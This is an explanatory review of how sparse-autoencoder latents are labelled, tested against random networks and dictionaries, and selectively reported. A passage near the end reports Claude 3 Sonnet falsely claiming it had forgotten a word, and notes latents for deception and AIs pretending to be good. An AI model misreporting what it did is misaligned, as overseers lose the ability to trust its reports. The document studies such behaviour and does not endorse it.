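Testing labels on weak as well as strong activations, as Paulo and colleagues do, makes it much easier to spot labels that are too narrow. Researchers can catch labels that are too broad by having a language model write new texts from the label and checking whether those texts activate the latent. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses both kinds of test, so a label can't score well on both just by being vague or very specific. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no labels. It gives a language model five passages, four of which activate the latent, and asks it to pick the odd one out. The four have similar activation strengths, so the test can show whether a latent's weak activations have anything in common.

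Some latents also look less legible than they are because labels usually describe the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. So they also score labels by how well they describe the effect of changing a latent. On average, latents whose ordinary labels scored badly on fuzzing did slightly better on this test.

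Many studies still use random passages as their examples of text on which a latent does not activate, and their scores can depend heavily on which models write and score the labels. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model wrote labels for the most important latents of an SAE trained on Pythia 1.4B, and another scored them. The average score for the same latents was 0.55 in one arrangement and 0.67 when the models swapped roles, where 0.5 is chance.

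Average interpretability scores can also hide the latents that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and found that the latents with the largest share of total activation were systematically less interpretable than the rest. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, made up about 8% of the activation on a given input. An average that counts every latent equally gives these ten almost no weight.

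Nearly all of these tests rely on a language model to recognise the pattern. As Feldhus and Kopf point out, this makes it hard to tell whether a high score reflects a good description or the scorer's own skill at matching patterns. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses human experts again. The system compares labels from three explainers on three scores, then experts sort a small number of latents into categories, and a classifier extends the categories to the rest. This separates bad labels from bad latents, which a single score can't do. One category covers labels that miss a shared piece of a word, like "coff", and another covers latents whose examples have no coherent pattern.

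Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the three explainers may share the same biases, and the experts can only recognise patterns that make sense to them. When OpenAI introduced automated labelling, it noted that a neuron might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A latent for such a concept would probably get a low score from the language models and be grouped with the latents that have no coherent pattern, where nobody could distinguish it from noise.

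## Comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries

High labelling scores are weak evidence of learned features if an untrained network scores just as high. Researchers check for this by applying the same method to a null model, which is built to lack what the method is meant to find. Control tasks for probes follow the same logic.

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a well-known 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis ran many tests without correcting for how many it ran. If a scan covers 1,000 places and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 places will seem to respond even if none does.

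For a neural network, the paper proposes rerunning the whole method on B randomised versions and calculating

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

If four out of 100 random versions do at least as well as the real one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. In one experiment, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of the network. As in Hewitt and Liang's tests, random weights preserve information about which words are in the text, and a word like "dreadful" is a strong clue that the review is negative. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

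A third experiment repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's search for geography on the small model Pythia 160M. A probe on the model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, already predicted about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. Passing these embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so towards the end of the model. The random layers' result weakens the claim that the layers compute a map, but not the claim that the model has learned where places are, because the embeddings are also trained. A null model for that second claim would need random embeddings too.

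### Legible latents in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs for trained and random networks. They used models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and three kinds of random network:

- one in which random noise replaced every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix
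- one in which the embeddings kept their trained values and noise replaced the other weights
- the model as it was before training began.

As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise, so that the same word had a different embedding every time it occurred. For each SAE, they picked 100 latents at random and used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write and score the labels.

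On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random networks did relatively worse at the smallest size. Reconstruction was also broadly similar for both kinds of network. Changing the dictionary size or using ten times as much training data made little difference. One SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active latents reconstructed activations much worse than the others, yet its labels scored about as well.

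Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in what the latents respond to. For each latent, they took the examples that activated it most strongly, calculated the share p of its activation that fell on each distinct token, and then computed the entropy of these shares, −Σ p log p. The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and, with base-2 logarithms, 3 if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks, it was lower and did not rise, because most latents continued to respond to only one token or a few. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of 3.5 million latents in five models, likewise found that single-token latents in trained models are concentrated in the first layer.

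The random versions of the largest model had latents for words such as "trainers", "papers", "tasks" and "Christian". The "Christian" latent was active on both Christian leaders and Hans Christian Andersen. Another latent was active on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and the Starkville symphony orchestra, but its automatic label described people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only the label might conclude that a random network had learned the concept of authority.

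In the random networks, labels tended to be less accurate for latents that were active on more tokens. The trained network also had latents that were active on many different tokens with accurate labels. These are much better candidates for learned concepts, but an average over 100 latents doesn't show them.

People who work on SAEs made a similar point when an early version of the paper appeared under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, one contributor argued that single-token latents are the easiest kind to label, since a language model can easily predict where "activates on this token" applies. The contributor also pointed to a latent that tracks position in the text, and did not expect a random network to have one. Another comment attributed the result to the evaluation method and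 included a bet that latents from random networks would be "qualitatively much worse". These replies explain the result quite well. They also imply that average labelling scores, which many studies report, count a latent for the word "papers" as much as one for deception.

### Why random networks keep sparse structure

A random network still receives ordinary text, in which most words are absent from most sentences. It also turns each word into the same vector every time. Suppose that an activation x is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are active. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

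Wx = (WD)z.

The directions are now the columns of WD, but z is the same, so the same few features are active. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, a layer that doubles the first neuron's output moves the directions from (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0.87), (1, −0.87) and (−2, 0). An SAE could learn the new directions just as it learned the old ones.

Real networks also apply nonlinear functions such as ReLU. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network with a ReLU and trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs. At the same accuracy, the SAEs trained on the outputs had sparser activity than those trained on the inputs. The same was true when the inputs were pure noise. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve structure already in the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect is more important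 in language models.

A latent can therefore be legible even if the network has learned nothing. A latent for "papers", for example, is legible because written English consists of words. Latents that respond to the same idea in several languages, or to both discussions of software backdoors and pictures of hidden cameras, are much harder to explain this way.

### Single-layer models and board games

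In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested a random network, which they made by shuffling the entries in each weight matrix of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens such as "span" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code, and the researchers could not interpret them sensibly. A human rater preferred the latents from the trained model.

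The automated scores were mixed. Claude wrote a label for each latent and used it to predict which next tokens the latent made more likely. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one. But when Claude used the labels to predict where the latents would be active, the shuffled model had the higher median score. Heap and colleagues cite this study as a case where automated scores distinguished trained from random networks, which is true only of the next-token scores. The difference is due to the single-token latents, because their activity is very easy to predict but shuffled weights give them no sensible effect on the output.

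Board games provide a cleaner comparison. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves, and on random versions of the same models. They listed properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and used two measures:

- **Coverage.** For each property, they found the latent that detects it best and took its F1 score. Coverage is the average over all properties.
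- **Reconstruction.** They selected latents that were right about some property at least 95% of the time, used them to fill in the board in new games, and calculated the F1 score of the result.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
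| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random networks' coverage looks slightly better than it is, because even a latent that is always active has an F1 of 0.33 for any property that holds in a fifth of positions. The random networks' reconstruction scores are close to zero, so the trained models' scores must depend on something learned in training.

The most likely reason for the contrast with Heap and colleagues' result is that no single move reveals the position of every piece. A network has to combine many moves to work out the board, so latents for single tokens are of little use. Heap and colleagues also suggest that useful ideas in chess, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the way most words are. In either case, comparisons with random networks are most informative about concepts that a model can't read directly from its input. Honesty is probably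 one of these concepts, though a model can read the word "honesty" directly.

Like probes, the board-game measures count only properties that the researchers listed, so they can't show what share of the learned features is legible.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Instead of randomising the model, researchers can randomise parts of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after testing SAEs on artificial data where they knew the right answer.

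The artificial data had 3,200 features with random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. The four kinds of SAE trained on this data each had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, so their size and sparsity were set correctly from the start.

When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, learned a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so recovery was possible. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, while TopK applies the limit to each input. Korznikov and colleagues think that this stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

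In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. These results strongly support the earlier finding that SAEs favour common features. They don't show whether the features that SAEs miss in a real model would be legible, because the artificial features have no meaning.

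Real activations have no known answer, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. The SAE still learns when each latent should be active.
- **Frozen encoder.** Random weights determine what each latent responds to. The SAE still learns how strong the response must be to count, and what direction to use.
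- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder learns freely.

They tested the dictionaries on labelling and on two other tasks. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates examples of a concept from other texts, then measures how accurately that latent identifies new examples. Causal editing replaces some latents' values with those from another input. For instance, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken in Paris.

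Handicapped dictionaries came close to fully trained ones on labelling (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and matched them on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single handicapped version did this well on all three. The table gives results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
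| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two models, three layers and two kinds of SAE, the fully trained dictionary explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It did significantly better on sparse probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and on causal editing in 20 of 30. Training usually helps, but often less than hoped.

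The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore only slightly better than an edit that does nothing, but the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is well above that baseline.

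### What the handicapped dictionaries could still learn

Labels describe when a latent is active, and two of the three handicapped versions were free to learn when their latents were active, so it is not very surprising that people and language models could make sense of them. The frozen encoder is a harder test, and only about 30% of its latents had labelling scores above 0.7. Even that 30% may not need much explanation, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found clear patterns in the top examples for random directions in BERT.

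Sparse probing has its own selection effect, because it uses whichever latent best fits the concept. The dictionaries for Gemma had 73,728 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents in such a large dictionary will correlate with a concept by chance.

They describe the soft-frozen decoder's changes to its random directions as "vanishingly small", but a direction can move far toward a real feature and still have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. Suppose u is a latent's starting direction and v is the direction of a real feature, perpendicular to u. The direction 0.8u + 0.6v satisfies the constraint, and its similarity to the feature is 0.6. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even a limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of 0.31 to the feature, and the editing score with that limit fell only to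 0.68. The soft-frozen dictionary could therefore have learned a good deal about the model's features, so its high scores are weaker evidence against the tests than they seem.

Korznikov and colleagues did have a reason to study small changes. In one ordinary SAE, variance explained reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to where they started. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a related problem when computing power was limited, where reconstruction could seem to have stopped improving while the directions from different seeds were hardly more alike than those of random dictionaries.

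All these dictionaries were applied to the activations of a trained model. If anything, their success suggests that people can find recognisable patterns in Gemma's activations with many different sets of directions, not that Gemma lacks legible features. Legibility is therefore poor evidence that a particular direction is one of the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". This criticism applies less to tests of individual latents, such as those on the code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, because researchers use them to compare specific alternative descriptions.

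### Several explanations that beat chance

Beating a null model is a fairly weak test of an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. In its example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Removing B leaves the output unchanged, which seems to show that A alone produces it. Removing A seems to show the same about B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. To rule both out, researchers have to set each unit to 1 in turn when the input is 0 and see that either one can change the output to 1.

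In a large network, it is much harder to know which interventions would distinguish between candidate explanations. Comparing the network with a random one wouldn't distinguish between them either, since each incomplete explanation could do far better on the real network. Researchers then have to choose on other grounds, and they are likely to prefer an explanation they can understand.

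## How researchers choose which features to report

A preference for explanations that people can understand also affects what researchers publish. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million working latents. At a minute each, one person working full time would need about a century to look through them, and a paper has room for a few dozen at most. Researchers therefore have to choose which latents to report, and several of the usual reasons for choosing one also favour legible latents.

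### Searching with prompts

SAE training does not use human concepts, but researchers usually use them when they search for latents to display. Templeton and colleagues mostly wrote a prompt about something that interested them and checked which latents were most active on a particular word. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the Golden Gate Bridge latent was the most active. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

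The most active latents often tracked punctuation or other details unrelated to the concept. The team therefore used sets of prompts, kept the latents that were active on all of them, and often dropped any that were also active on contrasting prompts. Claude wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. To find a latent for insecure code, the team fitted a classifier to the latents' activity on secure and vulnerable programs.

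A latent passes such a filter only if it matches a distinction that the researchers drew in advance, so the method shares the main limitation of probes. Templeton and colleagues also ran more open-ended searches, looking at the neighbours of latents they had already found and at latents with a large estimated effect on the model's next word. But they report that every method worked much better with automated labels, which gave them a quick sense of each latent. Researchers can easily overlook a latent with a vague or baffling label, even when it comes up in a search.

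Filtering can also make the reported features unrepresentative. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model questions about itself, they removed the latents that were also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts. They caution that the model might use a latent for harmful AI just to explain that it is harmless. The filter also removed whatever latents the model uses to answer ordinary questions, so the list probably makes the model's representation of itself look more dramatic than it is.

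A search that starts from human concepts tells us more if it can fail and the researchers report the failures. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Readers could not have estimated that share from examples of borough latents, however many they were shown.

### Clear examples and important topics

Templeton and colleagues chose the four latents they tested for specificity because these were straightforward to interpret, and they state that the four are "not intended to be a representative example". Choosing interpretable latents makes practical sense, because readers need examples they can check and researchers have to be able to say what a concept is to test whether it is present whenever a latent is active.

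Researchers also look for latents that might matter for safety. Templeton and colleagues list about 90 of these in an appendix, on topics from scam emails to biological weapons, including one for *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which an AI makes paperclips. The two dictionaries they come from have almost 13 million working latents together, so the list covers about seven in every million. Templeton and colleagues think it is unsurprising that such latents exist, because the training text contains many descriptions of betrayal, flattery and killer robots.

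Safety researchers reasonably prioritise topics such as deception over topics such as punctuation. But they define these topics in human terms, so they list a latent only if someone recognises what it is about. If the model had a dangerous representation that no one could describe, this search would miss it. The resulting list is therefore poor evidence that the representations that matter for behaviour are generally legible.

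Choosing interesting examples can mean leaving out legible ones, though. Lindsey and colleagues mostly set aside the "boring" parts of the model's computation, such as latents that represent only the fact that a prompt is about maths. Omitting these legible latents exaggerates how sophisticated a typical latent is but, if anything, understates how many are easy to describe.

### Latents that steer

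The most memorable demonstrations involve steering, so researchers also favour latents with a visible effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a latent outside its normal range to get an interesting result, and the strength that worked differed between latents. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the latent's maximum, so readers see only a setting that worked.

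The team also compared latents with directions computed from one or two examples of a concept and of its absence. They picked seven cases in which steering with the latent already worked, so the simpler method could at best match the latents. It steered the model about as well in two cases and failed in the other five. The researchers accept that it might match or beat latents with more examples.

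For *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Anthropic picked 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology. Steering any of them by a factor between −5 and 5 did not significantly reduce the model's score on a general knowledge test. Ronge and colleagues object that steering a latent could leave the score intact simply because the latent has little effect on the model.

A more systematic study suggests that legibility is a weak guide to steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an interpretability score based on automated labelling. For the steering score, another language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The three ratings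 were combined as

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a rating of zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A latent therefore can't score well by making the model produce incoherent text about its concept.

Wang and colleagues then took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. Kendall's rank correlation summarises the answer. If there are no ties, it is

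τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

The correlation between the two scores was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so they put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, but there was no clear relationship among those with about 500 or more active latents.

The researchers also tried selecting the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. This improved steering by about 53% on average over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering performance and interpretability fell to about zero. These results compare whole SAEs, so they don't directly show whether the more legible latents within one SAE steer better.

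Bad labels may explain some of the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that when researchers label latents using datasets already sorted by concept, instead of having a language model describe them, SAEs steer much better than an earlier benchmark study had found. Even then, steering with latents was not fully competitive with prompting the model.

Whether a latent steers the model also depends on the prompt. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two latents that both seem to be about the colour green and have similar top examples. When the researchers asked the model what colour grass is, suppressing the first latent changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent feeds into later latents about the codes that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this latent made the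 model give the code for blue. A team that had tried only the question about grass might have discarded the second latent, even though it has a clear function.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last, the right latent's average position was 0.457 when Opus saw only the top examples, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The average improved to 0.355 when Opus also saw the words each latent promotes and the later latents it connects to. Ten groups is a small sample, but the result suggests that the top examples papers usually display contain little information about which of several similar latents affects the output.

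If a paper shows only latents that are both legible and effective for steering, the two properties can seem correlated even when they aren't. Suppose that, out of a million latents, half are legible and a fifth steer the model well, and that the two properties are independent. Then 100,000 latents would have both. A paper could show 40 of these, and readers might conclude that legible latents generally steer well, although 80% of them don't.

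### Forty examples from a million latents

The same reasoning applies to legibility itself. Suppose a team displays 40 legible latents from a dictionary of a million. If 90% of the latents are legible, the team had 900,000 to choose from. If only 5% are, it still had 50,000. A competent search would almost certainly find 40 in either case, so

P(40 legible examples | 90% legible) / P(40 legible examples | 5% legible) ≈ 1.

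This likelihood ratio favors neither hypothesis, as in the earlier case of a search that continued until it found ten legible features. Showing 400 examples instead of 40 would hardly help, because a search could find 400 equally reliably under both hypotheses.

The number of latents examined is more informative about how common legible latents are. A team that looked at latents in random order until it found 40 legible ones would expect to examine about 44 if 90% were legible, and about 800 if 5% were. The number would be less useful if the team had searched with prompts, because that skips most of the dictionary.

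The cleanest solution is to fix the sample before looking at it. Suppose that 85 of 100 randomly chosen latents turn out to be legible. The likelihood ratio between a true share of 90% and one of 50% is

(0.9/0.5)⁸⁵ × (0.1/0.5)¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹.

The sample therefore favours 90% by about 160 billion to one, but it favours 80% over 90% by only about 1.5 to one. A hundred latents are plenty to show that most of a dictionary is legible if the judgments of legibility are sound, but they provide no evidence about features missing from the dictionary.

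### What researchers disclose

Researchers often say openly that they have chosen their examples. Lindsey and colleagues describe their 2025 case studies as successes and as "undoubtedly a biased sample". They also report that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is especially useful because it lets readers estimate roughly how many unsuccessful attempts were left out.

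The figure reflects success on prompts the researchers chose, not the share of the model that is legible. They acknowledge that success is difficult to quantify precisely. A failure could mean that the model used a method people would find alien, or that the transcoder missed the relevant latents. Even in the successful cases, the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

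The researchers labelled and grouped the latents before measuring the effects of changing them, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. But they did not register hypotheses in advance or make blinded comparisons, so their view that the method revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed is, as they put it, subjective.

Samuel Marks and colleagues originally described the demonstrations in *Sparse Feature Circuits* as covering "non-cherry-picked tasks of practical value". Ronge and colleagues take the removal of this phrase in a 2025 update as a sign that the field is becoming more aware of cherry-picking. The removal doesn't show that the original tasks were cherry-picked, since the phrase could have been cut for other reasons. Ronge and colleagues also argue that companies have a special duty to report fully when they study models that outsiders can't examine. Readers of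 *Scaling Monosemanticity* can't search Claude 3 Sonnet for latents that would make the paper's results less appealing.

SAE researchers have themselves made fun of selective reporting. An April Fools' post in 2024 presented a supposedly random selection of latents that seemed chosen to entertain, including one for events predicted by *The Simpsons* and one whose activity spelled out a message in Morse code. The post's fictional researchers also kept showing more of the text around a puzzling latent's examples until a pattern appeared. Someone who can keep adjusting the display in this way will probably find a pattern eventually.

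### What a chosen example can prove

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Olah and Jermyn defend learning from individual examples. They argue that a young field depends on qualitative observation because its researchers don't yet know what to measure. They recall a change to SAE training at Anthropic that looked promising in the summary statistics, until researchers inspected the latents and saw that the statistics were misleading. The comparisons with random networks support this point, since average labelling scores hid a difference that was clear from the latents.

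Olah and Jermyn try to tell real findings from wishful thinking by looking for what they call the "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the measuring instrument. Their main example is Robert Hooke's discovery of cells under a microscope. His discovery would still have been real if he had also looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never reported them.

This is a good argument that legible representations exist. One well-tested latent for errors in code shows that a model can represent errors in code, however many other latents the researchers passed over. But the argument doesn't show what share of latents are legible, just as Hooke's drawings could not show how much of the living world is made of cells. Researchers also don't have to pick the most appealing examples in order to look closely, since they could study 50 random latents just as closely.

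Olah and Jermyn add that the structure must come from the network itself. Their example is saliency maps, pictures meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's answer. Some of these maps look impressively structured mainly because the original image was. A latent's top examples can mislead in the same way, because they are text that people wrote. Even random networks have latents whose top examples share an obvious word.

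A very wide search can also turn up an impressive latent by luck, just as a brain scan of a dead salmon showed apparent responses. If each of a million meaningless latents had a one in 10,000 chance of passing some test, about 100 would pass, but there would be only about a 1% chance that any of them would pass a second, independent test that was equally strict. An existence proof therefore needs at least one test that played no part in the search. Lindsey and colleagues tried to follow this rule by running their validation experiments only after they had chosen their case studies.

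By this standard, the evidence about honesty is still thin. Claude 3 Sonnet can't forget a word on request, but it normally claims to have done so. When Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of a latent for openness and honesty, it answered accurately instead, as Carlsmith's argument would lead us to expect. But the published test of this latent covers only one prompt, and the result would fit a latent for revealing secrets about as well. More prompts, including some in which honesty and openness conflict, could distinguish the two.

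Existence proofs are also better for revealing safety problems than for ruling them out. If researchers find a latent that drives deception, they have learned something important about the model, however they found it. But if their methods found nothing wrong with a model, Lindsey and colleagues would treat this as only very modest evidence that it was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed a problem.

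## What random samples of features and neurons show

Sampling latents at random stops researchers from picking the ones that make the best examples. But someone still has to decide which sampled latents are legible, and that decision greatly affects the results. Published figures for the share of legible neurons range from under 2% to about 90%.

The most careful early attempt was part of Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One team member rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater looked at text from several intervals of each unit's activity, from weak to strong, and scored each interval from 0 to 14. The score depended on how confident the rater was in a hypothesis about the unit, how specific the hypothesis was, and how well it fitted both the text and the unit's effect on the next word. The rater scored 412 intervals from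 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

Because the ratings were blind, a rater who hoped that SAEs would win could not favour latents over neurons. A generous rater could still have scored both too high, but the zeros are reassuring, since someone who saw patterns everywhere would be unlikely to give half of the neurons a zero. However, all the scores came from one person, who was also an author, and the sample was small and drawn from a tiny model.

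The team rated weak activations as well as strong ones because they thought their earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples. In that work, summarised on LessWrong in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in ordinary models. A neuron's strongest examples can easily make it seem more interpretable than it is. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If its ten strongest activations all happened to be on Korean, it would look like a neuron for Korean.

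Random samples of latents are also public for a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* notes that Anthropic's online catalogue shows 1,000 randomly selected latents from each dictionary. Considering only sampling error, a reader who judged 700 of the 1,000 to be legible could estimate that between about 67% and 73% of that dictionary's latents are legible. A reader with a different standard might get a figure well outside that range.

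### Correcting for lenient judges

If we know how often judges make mistakes, we can correct for them. Let t be the true share of legible latents, a the share of legible latents that judges accept, and b the share of illegible latents that they wrongly accept. The share they rate as legible is then

r = at + b(1 − t), which gives t = (r − b) / (a − b).

Suppose judges rate 85% of a sample of latents as legible, and that they accept 95% of legible latents and 60% of illegible ones. The true share of legible latents is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or about 71%. This estimate depends heavily on how often judges accept illegible latents. If they accept 40% of them, the true share is 82%, and if they accept 80%, it is only 33%.

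Lenient judging also makes a sample less informative. If 85 of 100 latents are rated legible, the usual 95% margin of error is about seven points either way. The correction divides that margin by a − b, which is 0.35 here, so the true share could be between about 51% and 91%.

The experiments on BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that a false acceptance rate of 60% is possible. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of random sets of sentences and in 82% of the sets that most strongly activated a randomly chosen direction. If an illegible latent's examples look like random sentences, a raw figure of 85% becomes 88% after correction. If they look like the top examples for an arbitrary direction, it becomes 23%.

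Researchers can measure b by planting fakes in the sample, for example mixing the top examples of two unrelated latents and seeing how often judges find a single theme. The opposite error is harder to measure, because judges would reject a latent as noise if it represented something definite that they had no concept for.

### Cammarata's audits

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models are legible, although the ratings from 2023 suggest otherwise. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

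Neurons in these models can output positive or negative numbers, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. This is reasonable if the model uses the two signs for different purposes, but it makes the figure easier to reach than if both poles of a neuron had to be clean. A neuron that responded positively to cats and negatively to tax law would count as two clean poles. If each pole had a 90% chance of being clean, independently of the other, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles.

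The advantage of sampling neurons over sampling SAE latents is that the model fixes the set of neurons, so the set doesn't change with an SAE's random seed or leave out what the SAE failed to reconstruct. But a concept spread thinly across hundreds of neurons might not show up in the description of any of them. A random sample of neurons can therefore be used to estimate the share of neurons that are legible, which could differ from the share of features that are.

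The share of legible neurons can rise even if no more of the network becomes legible. In the SoLU work, changing the function that computes each neuron's output raised the share of neurons with a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60% without hurting the model's performance. But according to the summary, the change may have hidden other features, making some that were already hard to interpret even harder.

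Cammarata attributes the remaining mess to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under the superposition hypothesis, by contrast, a network represents unrelated things in the same neuron when it lacks the capacity to represent them separately.

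His best evidence against superposition comes from the image model InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were when he retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for particular kinds, but did not start mixing unrelated things. If lack of room caused the mixing, the smallest networks should have mixed the most. This comparison is more convincing than the headline percentage, because a lenient judge would probably be lenient at every size. However, the evidence is from image models, and the improved architecture might also have made some features harder to find in individual neurons, as SoLU may have done.

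### The cat, the car and the pool table

Cammarata also went back to the famous cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55. People had already considered whether a single concept might cover both cats and cars. The explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* suggests "sleekness" as a candidate, which would mean that snakes and ferrets should also activate the neuron. According to the explainer, researchers tried this and found that such neurons respond only to cats and cars.

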